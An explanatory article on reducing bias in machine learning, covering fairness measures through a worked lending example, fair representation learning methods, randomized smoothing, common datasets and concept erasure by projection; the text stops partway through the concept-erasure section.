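# Fair representation learning and randomized smoothing for reducing bias in machine learning models

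## Fairness measures and the two techniques in outline

Fair representation learning and randomized smoothing are two ways of reducing bias in machine learning models. Fair representation learning changes the data, re-encoding each person's record so that nobody can read sensitive attributes from it. These are characteristics, such as sex, race or age, on which decisions should not depend. Randomized smoothing changes the model by averaging its answers over many slightly altered copies of a person's record, so that a small difference between two people cannot change the decision much. Fair representation learning mostly serves equality between groups, while randomized smoothing mostly serves similar treatment of similar people. A decision rule can satisfy either idea of fairness while badly violating the other.

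### A lending example

A bank has 200 loan applicants, 100 from a Blue group and 100 from a Green group, and wants to lend to those who will repay. Sixty of the Blue applicants and 40 of the Green applicants would repay. These shares, 60% and 40%, are the groups' base rates. The town has two postcodes, and most Blue applicants live in the north one while most Green applicants live in the south one.

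| | Blue, north | Blue, south | Green, north | Green, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Would repay | 48 | 12 | 8 | 32 |
| Would default | 32 | 8 | 12 | 48 |

Within each group, postcode does not predict repayment. Blue applicants repay at 60% in both halves of town, and Green applicants at 40%. Suppose the bank, in good faith, deletes the group column and trains a model on postcode alone. In the pooled data, 56 of the 100 northerners repay (48 + 8), against 44 of the 100 southerners, so a model trained to maximize accuracy approves the north and refuses the south. It approves 80 Blue applicants and 20 Green applicants. The groups' approval rates therefore differ by 60 percentage points, although their repayment rates differ by only 20 and the model never saw the group column.

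The postcode is a proxy feature here, meaning a permitted input that partly reveals the sensitive attribute. Guessing "Blue" for every northerner and "Green" for every southerner gives the right answer for 160 of the 200. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call the deletion strategy "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because of such proxies. The classic real case is redlining, in which lenders refuse whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there.

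Deleting the postcode as well would fix the toy example, but it would leave the bank with no information on which to base a decision. Real records have many columns, each of which may reveal a little about the protected attribute, and this can do harm even if nobody knows about it. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) cite an informal study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends, so removing that entry from his own profile would have hidden very little.

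### Equality between groups

Write Ŷ = 1 when the bank approves an applicant and Y = 1 when the applicant would repay. The simplest group measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between the groups' approval rates:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | Blue) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Green)|

For the postcode rule, this is |0.80 − 0.20| = 0.60. Many papers call the same idea statistical parity. For more than two groups, *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest difference between any two.

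The demographic parity formula does not include Y, and Hardt and colleagues, following Dwork and colleagues, raise two objections that follow from this. First, strict parity rules out a perfectly accurate rule whenever base rates differ. A bank with perfect foresight would approve exactly the people who repay, 60 Blue and 40 Green, and would have a gap of 0.20. Second, a bank could have a gap of zero while approving 40 reliable Blue applicants and 40 Green applicants who will all default.

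That second rule can arise without malice when a bank has little data on Green applicants and picks among them almost at random while picking well among Blue ones. It can also be deliberate. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) describes an employer who keeps parity among interview candidates by inviting unqualified members of the protected group, expecting them to fail. Dwork and colleagues call this the self-fulfilling prophecy, since the resulting bad record can later serve to justify discrimination.

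Hardt and colleagues proposed two measures that bring Y back in. Equal opportunity asks that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Blue) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Green)

These rates, called true positive rates, are 48/60 = 80% for Blue and 8/40 = 20% for Green under the postcode rule, a gap of 0.60. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and also equal false positive rates, where the false positive rate is the chance of approval among people who would default. The postcode rule's false positive rates are 32/40 = 80% for Blue and 12/60 = 20% for Green, so it fails this requirement too. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) combines the two requirements into a single number by adding the difference in false positive rates to the difference in false negative rates. On this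 scale, which runs from 0 to 2, the postcode rule scores 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 and perfect foresight scores 0.

The reliability of these measures depends on the quality of the labels. A bank learns who repays only from the people it chose to lend to, and in other fields the "true" label is somebody's past decision. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, accept the argument that demographic parity may be the more suitable measure when historical decisions are biased, because it does not depend on them. The choice between parity and equalized odds therefore depends largely on how much one trusts Y.

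### Similar treatment of similar people

None of the group measures protects any particular applicant. Dwork and colleagues supplied the standard definition that does, now known as individual fairness. Let M(x) be the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person x, and let d(x, y) be a similarity metric, a rule that gives the distance between two people for the decision at hand, from 0 (alike in every way that matters) to 1. The requirement, for every pair of people, is

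D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. D is a distance between outcomes, typically the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a yes-or-no loan decision, it is the difference between two people's chances of approval.

To apply this, the bank needs a relevant fact about each applicant, such as whether their income is steady or irregular. Suppose 60 Blue applicants and 20 Green ones have a steady income. In both groups, 80% of those with steady incomes and 30% of those with irregular incomes repay, which gives the same base rates as before. A regulator then sets the metric to 0 for two people with the same kind of income and to 0.5 for two people with different kinds, because their chances of repaying differ by 0.5.

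The first of two further lending rules is a quota. The bank approves every steady earner and a randomly chosen half of the 80 irregular Green earners. Each group then gets 60 loans, so the demographic parity gap is zero. But the quota fails the individual fairness measure, because an irregular earner has a 50% chance of a loan if Green and none if Blue, even though the distance between them is 0 under the metric.

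The other rule is a weighted lottery that approves each steady earner with probability 0.8 and each irregular earner with probability 0.3, whatever their group. People with the same kind of income now have identical chances, and people with different kinds have chances 0.5 apart, the most the metric allows, so the rule is individually fair. On average it approves 60 Blue applicants and 40 Green ones, so it fails demographic parity with a gap of 0.20. It also fails equal opportunity, because the Blue applicants who would repay include more steady earners than the Green ones do.

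| Rule | Approvals, Blue / Green | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap | Individually fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the north | 80 / 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | no |
| Perfect foresight | 60 / 40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 40 reliable Blue, 40 defaulting Green | 40 / 40 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | no |
| Quota filled by lot | 60 / 60 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | no |
| Weighted lottery | 60 / 40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.32 | yes |

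Perfect foresight fails in the last column because this metric considers only income. Two steady earners are at distance 0 but get opposite decisions if one will repay and the other won't. Dwork and colleagues write that the metric would ideally capture the truth about who is alike, but in practice will be society's best current approximation. They want it to be public, open to revision, and typically imposed by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation.

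Whether a rule counts as fair depends heavily on the regulator's choice of metric. Approving steady earners and refusing everyone else is unfair under this metric, because people only 0.5 apart in distance receive outcomes that are 1 apart. If the regulator had set that distance at 1, the same rule would pass, with a demographic parity gap of 0.40. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying the metric is among the most challenging parts of their framework. Zemel and colleagues object that the problem of fair classification has to some extent become the problem of finding a fair distance function.

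Dwork and colleagues proved an exact link between individual and group fairness. The largest demographic parity gap an individually fair rule can have is the earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest total movement that turns one group's mix of people into the other's, where each movement counts as the share of people moved times the distance. Turning the Blue mix (60% steady earners) into the Green mix (20%) means moving 40% of people a distance of 0.5, for a total of 0.20. So no individually fair rule at this bank can have a parity gap above 0.20, and the weighted lottery reaches that limit. Individual fairness guarantees near parity when the groups are close under the metric, but its guarantee for groups is weak when they are far apart.

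A loan advertising example in the same paper shows how weakly a minority is protected by a rule that similar people be treated similarly. The minority makes up 10% of the population, and the metric splits everyone into two groups by something like credit score. The low-scoring group contains nine-tenths of the minority and an equal number of people from the majority, who are only a tenth of the majority. Under the metric, a lender may show low scorers a worse offer. A hostile lender can replace that offer with an advertisement designed to drive people away. It then loses nearly all of its minority customers and keeps about 90% of the others, without treating similar people differently. Imposing parity would prevent this, but here it would also force the lender to treat almost everyone alike and ignore credit scores.

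McNamara and colleagues describe group fairness as equal outcomes and individual fairness as equal treatment. The two can conflict, as the quota and the lottery do.

### Data producers and data consumers

Much of the work on fair representations assumes that one party holds the data and another, with different interests, makes the predictions. The data producer releases a prepared version of the data, and data consumers train their own models on it, for purposes the producer may not know. In McNamara and colleagues' example, the producer is a credit bureau, the consumer is a bank, and a government authority acts as regulator. Dwork and colleagues had in mind an advertising network that sorted web visitors into 66 market segments, which a credit card company used to choose the card to show each visitor.

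Pouget and colleagues place the same roles inside one company, whose leadership holds sensitive data on users and wants engineering, sales and marketing to build models with it. If each team trains on the raw data, someone has to audit each model separately, which can become prohibitively complex and expensive. Instead, one designated team can clean the data once, and the company can then estimate the fairness of all later models from the cleaned data. The saving grows with the number of models.

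The arrangement also requires less trust in the consumer. Madras and colleagues distinguish a consumer who is indifferent to fairness and only wants accuracy from one who is trying to discriminate. Protection against the second also covers the first, since a consumer who isn't trying to discriminate will not discriminate more than one who is. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *FARE*, state the promise in full, which is that any classifier trained on the released data should be fair, whatever the consumer intends. A producer who tests one classifier and finds it fair has poor evidence that the promise holds. McNamara and colleagues warn that a consumer interested only in accuracy may have a perverse incentive to run the test with a weak model, which makes the data look fairer than they are.

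The producer does not need the consumer's labels for this, so the bank can keep its repayment records to itself. McNamara and colleagues use the term "cost of mistrust" for what this arrangement loses compared with one trusted party that sees all the data. The protection covers only models that use the released data and nothing else, so a bank removes it by adding the postcodes back from its own files.

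### The two techniques

In fair representation learning, the producer trains an encoder, a function that turns each applicant's record into a list of numbers called the representation. Zemel and colleagues, who introduced the approach, gave the encoder two competing aims, to keep as much information about the person as possible and to remove whatever reveals group membership. If a downstream classifier, meaning one that a consumer trains on the representation, approved Blue and Green applicants at different rates, its decisions would be a way of telling Blue from Green. No such classifier can exist if the representation offers no way of telling the groups apart. Demographic parity is therefore the usual target, and the same argument applied separately to people who would repay and people who would default yields equalized odds. One well-known method trains the encoder against an adversary,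 a second model that tries to guess the group from the representation. At the bank, income is a proxy feature (60 steady earners against 20), so hiding the group completely also removes some information about income and makes loan decisions less accurate.

Randomized smoothing is applied to a finished model of any kind rather than to the data. It makes many copies of an applicant's record, adds random noise to each, runs the model on every copy, and uses the average or majority answer as the decision. The result is called a smoothed classifier. Two applicants with nearly the same record produce nearly the same distribution of noisy copies, so their averaged answers cannot be far apart. The technique began as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered very slightly to flip a model's answer. Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*,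 noticed that a model whose answers flip so easily also violates individual fairness, and adapted the defence to enforce Dwork and colleagues' condition. Smoothing therefore usually targets individual fairness. It does not use group membership, so it is not designed to close the gap between Blue and Green.

### Datasets

Experiments on both techniques often use the same few public datasets. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 articles on fairness and found Adult in 118 and COMPAS in 81. They advise scepticism towards sweeping real-world claims based on these two datasets, and the entries below give some of the reasons.

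- Adult contains 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, found that this threshold lay at the 88th percentile of income for Black Americans and the 89th for women, and that the measured unfairness of a model changes a good deal when the threshold moves.
- ACSIncome is the replacement that Ding and colleagues built from newer census data. It keeps the $50,000 threshold, and its nationwide version for 2018 has 1,664,500 people.
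- Heritage Health holds records of about 150,000 patients, with age and sex as the sensitive attributes. The original task was to predict days in hospital in the following year, though Pouget and colleagues use an index of the patient's illnesses instead.
- COMPAS covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and the task is to predict whether they will reoffend within two years. The label actually records re-arrest, so local policing habits are part of the "truth" against which researchers compute equal opportunity.
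- CelebA consists of 202,599 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels each. One of the labels is "Attractive", which *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) treats as a record of the annotators' own judgements.

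## Training an encoder to hide a sensitive attribute

An encoder that gives every applicant the same list of numbers hides group membership perfectly, but no bank could use the result. Most methods therefore balance hiding against usefulness by minimizing a weighted sum of three losses:

L = α · L_task + β · L_rec + γ · L_fair

A loss is a number that rises as performance gets worse. The task loss measures how badly a classifier attached to the encoder predicts a label, such as repayment. The reconstruction loss measures how badly another model, the decoder, rebuilds the original record from the representation. The fairness loss measures how much the representation reveals about the sensitive attribute. The data producer chooses the weights α, β and γ, and only their ratios matter.

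A larger α favors information that helps with one particular prediction over the rest. A larger β keeps more of the record, including columns that no current task needs, which suits a producer who doesn't know what data consumers will want to predict. A producer without labels can set α to zero. A larger γ hides more, but if it is too large, the loss is lowest when the representation is constant and therefore useless. In *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025) call representations built for one task specialized and those built for many tasks general. They argue that high accuracy requires some specialization.

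The reconstruction and fairness losses conflict, since a perfect reconstruction of a record includes the postcode, which can reveal the person's group. Many methods reduce this conflict by giving the decoder the sensitive attribute as a separate input, so the representation doesn't have to encode it for reconstruction. The methods differ most in the fairness loss, because how much the representation reveals about the group has to be expressed as a number that training can lower in small steps.

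### Prototypes

Zemel and colleagues' method of 2013 described each person by their closeness to a few prototypes, which are invented typical people. If the prototypes are v₁ to v_K, the representation of a person x is a list of K probabilities:

M_k(x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j))

Here d is a distance, and training adjusts both the prototypes and the weight that d gives to each column of the record. The three losses were:

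- **Fairness:** for each prototype, the difference between the two groups' average probabilities, summed over all prototypes.
- **Reconstruction:** the squared difference between a person's record and the mixture of prototypes given by their probabilities.
- **Task:** the error of a prediction made by mixing K numbers, one for each prototype, in the same proportions.

Suppose the bank starts with one prototype for steady earners and one for irregular earners, and every applicant fully matches one of them. Steady earners make up 60% of Blue applicants and 20% of Green ones, so the fairness loss is |0.6 − 0.2| + |0.4 − 0.8| = 0.8. Training then moves the prototypes and changes the distance measure until the group averages are closer.

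This loss compares only group averages, so it can be zero even when decisions favour one group. Suppose every Blue applicant has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, while half of the Green applicants have 1 and 0 and the other half have 0 and 1. Both groups average 0.5 on each prototype, so the fairness loss is zero. But a consumer who approves everyone above 0.9 on the first prototype would lend to half the Green applicants and no Blue ones. Equal averages guarantee equal average scores if a classifier takes a weighted sum of the probabilities, as Zemel and colleagues' did, but they don't guarantee equal approval rates if it applies a cut-off.

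### Training against an adversary

Edwards and Storkey (2016), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, searched for any pattern in the representation that could reveal the sensitive attribute, rather than comparing averages as earlier work had. They trained an adversary to guess the attribute from the representation, and trained the encoder to make those guesses fail. Their method already combined the adversary with task and reconstruction losses, according to Sahyouni, Vowels and colleagues (2025) in *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations*.

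Madras and colleagues' method of 2018, known as LAFTR, tied the adversary's loss to particular fairness measures. It used an encoder, a classifier, a decoder and an adversary, and one training step went as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of applicants, with their records, groups and repayment labels.
2. Run the encoder to get each applicant's representation.
3. From the representations, let the classifier predict repayment, the decoder rebuild the records and the adversary predict the groups.
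4. Compute the losses and combine them with the weights α, β and γ.
5. Keep the adversary fixed, and change the encoder, classifier and decoder slightly so that the task and reconstruction losses fall and the adversary's error rises.
6. Keep those three fixed, and change the adversary slightly so that its error falls.

Many later methods merge the last two steps with a gradient reversal layer, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015 for adapting classifiers to new kinds of data. A gradient gives, for each adjustable number in a network, how the loss would change if that number rose slightly. Training computes gradients backwards from the adversary's loss, first through the adversary and then through the encoder. The reversal layer sits between the two. It leaves the representation unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the backward pass.

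Suppose that raising one of the encoder's weights by 0.01 would lower the adversary's loss by 0.002. Ordinary training would raise the weight. After the change of sign, training lowers it, which makes the group harder to predict. The adversary's weights lie on the other side of the layer, so they receive the normal gradient. A single backward pass therefore trains the encoder to raise the adversary's loss and the adversary to lower it.

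LAFTR scored the adversary by adding the share of Blue applicants it identified correctly to the share of Green applicants it identified correctly, then subtracting 1, so that a small minority counted as much as the majority. If the bank's representation consisted of the postcode alone, the best adversary would predict "Blue" for the north and "Green" for the south, and would score 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Approving everyone in the north and no one in the south would give a demographic parity gap of the same size, because each approval can be read as a prediction of "Blue" and each rejection as a prediction of "Green". A score of zero shows only that this particular adversary does no better than chance, and a limit that holds for every possible classifier needs a separate proof.

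### Adversaries for equalized odds

An adversary that sees only the representation penalizes the encoder even when the representation predicts repayment perfectly. For example, the representation might record only whether an applicant will repay. Since 60% of Blue applicants will repay and 60% of Green applicants will default, an adversary that labels repayers "Blue" and defaulters "Green" scores 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Training would then push the encoder to obscure whether applicants will repay, which the bank needs to know, even though perfect prediction satisfies equalized odds.

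The remedy is to test the adversary separately among people with the same true label. LAFTR's version for equalized odds can also give the adversary the label, and it adds up the adversary's scores for repayers and defaulters. If the representation encodes only who will repay, all repayers look the same whatever their group, and so do all defaulters. The adversary then scores zero, so perfect foresight isn't penalized. If the representation encodes the postcode instead, the adversary can still use it to predict group, because 80% of Blue and 20% of Green applicants live in the north among both repayers and defaulters. It scores 0.6 in each class, or 1.2 in total, which matches the equalized odds gap of the "approve the north" rule. Leaving out the defaulters gives a test for equal opportunity.

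*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao et al., 2020) introduced CFair, a method with the same aim that trains a separate adversary for each label class. All such class-conditional methods need ground-truth labels to train the encoder, though not to use it afterward, and any bias in those labels also enters the fairness loss.

### Why adversarial training is unstable

Ordinary training lowers one fixed loss. In adversarial training, each network's improvement changes the loss that the other network faces, and small steps may never settle. A game with two numbers shows the problem. The encoder controls x and lowers the product x · y, while the adversary controls y and raises it. The balance point is x = y = 0. If both move at once with a step size of 0.1, the updates are

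x_new = x − 0.1y and y_new = y + 0.1x

Each update multiplies the distance from the balance point by √1.01, so the pair circles outwards and after 100 steps is 64% further away than at the start. Real networks behave in more complicated ways, but the same kind of circular motion occurs in them, and smaller or alternating steps help to control it.

The adversary's loss can also be high when the representation still reveals the group, because a confidently wrong adversary has a higher loss than one that guesses at random. Suppose the adversary has learned to predict Blue from high values of the representation. The encoder can raise the loss sharply by swapping the codes so that Green applicants get the high values. The group is still just as easy to predict, and the adversary learns the new code after a few more steps. Sinigaglia and colleagues describe a remedy by Roy and Boddeti that trains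 the encoder to make the adversary's prediction as uncertain as possible rather than as wrong as possible.

The encoder and adversary also have to be well matched. If the adversary is too weak to detect the sensitive attribute, the encoder gets no signal to remove it, even when a stronger model could easily predict the group. Sinigaglia and colleagues cite several studies in which representations that seemed fair during training failed against a stronger adversary afterwards. Kong, Kim and Kim (2025) point out in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* that methods like LAFTR need an adversarial contest for each category, which makes them slow and unstable when there are many categories.

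### Penalties without an adversary

The alternative is to compute the fairness loss from the batch with a fixed formula. Louizos and colleagues did this in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2016). A variational autoencoder turns each record into a small cloud of possible representations, draws one at random, and trains a decoder to rebuild the record from it. Louizos and colleagues gave the decoder the sensitive attribute separately and added a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is

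MMD² = average k(Blue, Blue) + average k(Green, Green) − 2 · average k(Blue, Green)

The kernel k measures how similar two representations are, from near 1 for close ones to near 0 for distant ones. The penalty is large when members of one group resemble each other more than they resemble the other group. If the representation is the postcode, and k is 1 for the same postcode and 0 for different ones, the result is 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.72. If both groups lived half in the north and half in the south, it would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. With a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it also detects differences that a comparison of averages misses.

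Another family of penalties limits mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, measured here in bits. At the bank, learning an applicant's postcode reveals 0.28 bits of the 1 bit needed to know the group. Mutual information is hard to compute for long lists of numbers, so researchers minimize an upper bound on it. Write X for the record, S for the sensitive attribute and Z for a representation computed from X alone. Then

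I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S)

The first term on the right is the information the representation contains about the record. The second is the information it adds for somebody who already knows the group. For the postcode, the difference is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. A producer can lower the first term by forcing the representation to be compact, and raise the second by training a decoder to reconstruct X accurately from the representation and S. Moyer and colleagues built such a method from a variational autoencoder, without an adversary. However, a poor decoder makes the bound loose, and Sinigaglia and colleagues criticize such methods for optimizing fairness indirectly.

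A 2025 method by Sinigaglia and colleagues compares each group's representations with the same target, a normal distribution. It uses the characteristic function, a set of averages that completely determines a distribution. During training, the method draws random points, evaluates each group's characteristic function there, and penalizes the squared difference from the known values for the normal distribution. If every group matches the target, the groups also match each other. Sinigaglia and colleagues say that using a fixed target, instead of matching the groups directly to each other, makes training simpler and more stable.

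Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, use distance covariance, which asks whether people who differ in the sensitive attribute also tend to lie further apart in the representation. For randomly drawn people, marked by primes, its squared form is

DC(S, Z) = E[|S − S′| · |Z − Z′|] − 2E[|S − S′| · |Z − Z″|] + E|S − S′| · E|Z − Z′|

where E is an average and the bars stand for distances. It is zero exactly when S and Z are independent. Coding the bank's groups and postcodes as 0 and 1 gives 0.34 − 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.09. The full objective adds a multiple of this penalty to the task loss and subtracts a multiple of the distance covariance between the representation and the label, which rewards the encoder for keeping task information. The formula needs no adversary and no choice of kernel width.

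For equalized odds, Shi and colleagues compute the same penalty within each label class and weight each class in proportion to the fourth power of its share of the population. In a binary dataset with 25% positive labels, the positive class would get only about 1.2% of the weight. They acknowledge that this gives a weak guarantee for rare classes, and equal opportunity often concerns the rare class.

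#### Continuous attributes

Age is continuous, and sorting people into age bands can hide large differences. Suppose a quarter of a bank's applicants are in their twenties, a quarter are in their thirties and half are 40 or over. The bank approves nobody in their twenties, everybody in their thirties and half of the applicants at each age from 40 up. If applicants are split into two bands at 40, both bands have a 50% approval rate and the demographic parity gap is zero. Generalized demographic parity instead takes the absolute difference between the approval rate at each age and the overall rate, and averages it over the whole population. Here it is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25.

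Narrower age bands contain fewer people, and there may be only one person of each exact age. Kong and colleagues avoid bands by using data from people of similar ages. For each person in the batch, their method weights every other person, giving less weight to those further away in age. It then uses MMD to compare the weighted distribution of representations with the distribution for everyone, and averages the result over the batch. For equal opportunity, it makes the same comparison using only people with positive labels.

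Kong and colleagues tested the method on Adult, with age as the sensitive attribute, and on data about crime in US communities, with the share of Black residents as the attribute. The method balanced accuracy and fairness better than LAFTR with the attribute split into two bands. It also beat an MMD penalty with more bands, whose results stopped improving beyond ten bands on Adult and three on the crime data.

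### Recent comparisons

In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (December 2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues compared several fairness losses on the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They trained a neural network to predict income with each loss added in turn, and tuned the loss's weight. The table gives results as percentages and gaps in percentage points, with standard deviations over repeated runs after the ± sign.

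| Fairness loss | What it acts on | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.6 | 16.5 ± 0.9 | 8.4 |
| Adversarial debiasing | representation | 81.6 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 |
| Direct penalty on the parity gap | predictions | 82.4 | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 20.2 |
| MMD | representation | 81.9 | 2.5 ± 0.5 | 17.5 |
| Mutual information | predictions | 81.8 | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 12.5 |
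| Cauchy-Schwarz | predictions | 83.3 | 2.4 ± 0.9 | 2.3 |

Adversarial debiasing lowered accuracy by four points and left the average demographic parity gap unchanged. The gap's standard deviation was about eight times that of the network without a fairness loss, so an individual run could have a gap well below or well above the average. Accuracy also varied more from run to run than with the direct penalty. Liu and colleagues think this is probably because adversarial objectives are harder to optimize. They tested one adversarial method, which was not LAFTR, so the result doesn't show what a better-designed adversary can do.

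The direct penalty adds the difference between the groups' average predicted scores to the loss. This is almost exactly the quantity that the table reports, so the penalty's success is unsurprising. It also makes only one classifier fair. The representation inside the network may still reveal sex, and a data consumer who trained a new classifier on it would have no protection. The MMD row is the more relevant comparison for a data producer, because the MMD penalty acts on the representation and still reached 2.5 points.

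Both penalties more than doubled the equal opportunity gap. High earners are less common among women in the Adult dataset, so to label equal shares of men and women as high earners, a model usually has to treat actual high earners differently by sex. Class-conditional losses are meant to avoid this conflict.

Liu and colleagues' own proposal, the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, resembles MMD but measures the angle between two distributions instead of the distance, which makes it less sensitive to differences in scale. It appears to avoid the conflict, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. In a separate test of kernel widths on the same data, a width of 10, which Liu and colleagues give as an example of their main setting, left a demographic parity gap of 20.3 points. This seems inconsistent with the gap of 2.4 in the main comparison. At the two narrowest widths the gap was 3 to 4 points,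 but accuracy fell to 24.8%, the share of high earners in the data, apparently because the model labelled nearly everybody a high earner.

Sahyouni and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy a fairness loss by performing equally badly for every group. Their own loss rewards both high accuracy and similar accuracy across groups. But equal accuracy alone does little to hide the sensitive attribute. In the settings they list for Adult, the demographic parity gap was still between 0.19 and 0.27, and a random forest trained on the representation identified sex with a balanced accuracy of about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

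#### Better results for adversaries

Adversarial methods did better in Shi and colleagues' experiments, though the results depended more on the adversary's design and placement than on whether one was used. Their main measure is the largest demographic parity gap across all possible cut-offs on the predicted score. On Adult, this gap was 12.5 points for an ordinary logistic regression and 7.3 for the distance-covariance method. The equalized-odds versions of CFair and LAFTR both reduced it to 6.6 points, but their accuracies were 77.7% and 77.3%, compared with 79.2% for the distance-covariance method. An older adversarial method that acted on the predictions left a gap of 29.3 points, far worse than no intervention.

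The adversarial methods were less consistent elsewhere. On tweets labelled by sentiment, with the writer's dialect as the sensitive attribute, the gap in true positive rates was 39.0 points without a fairness loss. LAFTR reduced it to 12.8 points (standard deviation 4.5), and distance covariance reduced it to 10.5 points (standard deviation 0.5).

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the representation itself was fair or only the classifier trained with it. They froze the encoder, discarded the classifier and trained a new one for the same task with no fairness loss. On Adult, the largest gap over all cut-offs rose only from 7.3 to 7.5 points. On CelebA, where the task was to recognize wavy hair and the sensitive attribute was gender, it rose from 18.0 to 19.5, compared with 48.1 for the ordinary model. Penalizing predictions directly gives no reason to expect fairness to persist when the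 classifier is replaced.

#### A pretrained fair encoder

All the encoders above need training for a particular dataset and sensitive attribute. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) removes that step with a model called FairTFM. A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance on many tables. Given a new table's labelled rows as examples, it predicts the missing labels without further training.

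Kenfack and colleagues trained FairTFM on 300,000 artificial tables. For each table, they remove a random column from the ordinary inputs and treat it as the sensitive attribute. They split the rows into examples, which the model receives with their labels and sensitive values, and queries, which it receives without them. One part of the network predicts the queries' labels. Another part, the adversary, predicts their sensitive values through a gradient reversal layer, which trains the shared encoder to hide those values. A fairness weight multiplies the adversary's loss. A bank can then mark sex as the sensitive column in its examples without needing to know the sex of new applicants. Gradient reversal is convenient here because one adversary works for all the tables, even though the sensitive attribute differs between them.

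Kenfack and colleagues tested how well the sensitive attribute was hidden by training probes, which are new models that predict the attribute from a finished representation. They used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on income data from Alabama. A probe's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over sex, race and age, the AUC was 0.783 for the raw data and 0.746 for the same kind of network without the fairness parts. With a fairness weight of 25, it fell to 0.542.

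That is close to guessing, and the probe was new, so the result doesn't depend on the adversary used in training. The evidence that useful information survived is weaker. The AUC for predicting income fell only from 0.834 to 0.805, but that was with a fairness weight of 0.7. Raising the weight to 25 lowered average accuracy from 72.9% to 68.8% over 120 prediction tasks from US census data, and reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.077 to 0.059. TabPFNv2.5, a leading model without fairness training, had an accuracy of 77.0% and a gap of 0.121, although it is a larger and more refined network.

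Kenfack and colleagues define a fair representation as one that contains no information about the sensitive attribute among people with the same label, which is the condition for equalized odds. Their adversary doesn't receive the label, so training pushes towards demographic parity instead. The average equalized odds gap was still lower, at 0.072 with a weight of 25, compared with 0.145 for TabPFNv2.5. Kenfack and colleagues also trained XGBoost classifiers on FairTFM's representations of the Alabama data and on Zemel and colleagues' prototypes. With sex as the sensitive attribute, FairTFM gave the better combinations of accuracy and fairness, although FairTFM itself hadn't been trained on those data.

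## Erasing a sensitive attribute from an already trained model

An organisation that wants fair representations may start from a language or image model that somebody else trained and that would cost too much to retrain. Concept erasure methods edit such a model's representations without retraining it. Most look for the directions in the representation that predict the sensitive attribute and remove them by projection. The edit takes little compute, and the best-known version has an exact guarantee that linear classifiers cannot predict the attribute from the edited representation, but this guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers.

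### Projection in two dimensions

Suppose the bank represents each applicant by two numbers. The first, p, is 1 for the north postcode and 0 for the south. The second, s, is 1 for a steady income and 0 for an irregular one. Within each group, income doesn't depend on postcode. The average Blue applicant is at (0.8, 0.6) and the average Green applicant at (0.2, 0.2), a difference of (0.6, 0.4).

To project out this direction, the bank keeps only each applicant's position at right angles to it, which is proportional to

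t = 3s − 2p

The Blue average of t is 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the Green average is 3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2. A logistic regression trained to predict the group from t will give t a weight of zero and put everyone's chance of being Blue at 50%.

| | North, steady | North, irregular | South, steady | South, irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of t | 1 | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| Blue applicants | 48 | 32 | 12 | 8 |
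| Green applicants | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |

### From INLP to LEACE

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the model's representations, then projects out the direction that the classifier uses. It repeats this until a new linear classifier does no better than chance.

A classifier's direction is not exactly the difference between the group averages, so removing it once may not be enough. At the bank, a logistic regression gives postcode (p) a weight of 2.77 and income (s) a weight of 1.79. Projecting out that direction leaves 2.77s − 1.79p, which averages 0.23 for Blue applicants and 0.20 for Green ones. A second classifier can use this small difference to predict the group, and a second pass then removes the only remaining dimension.

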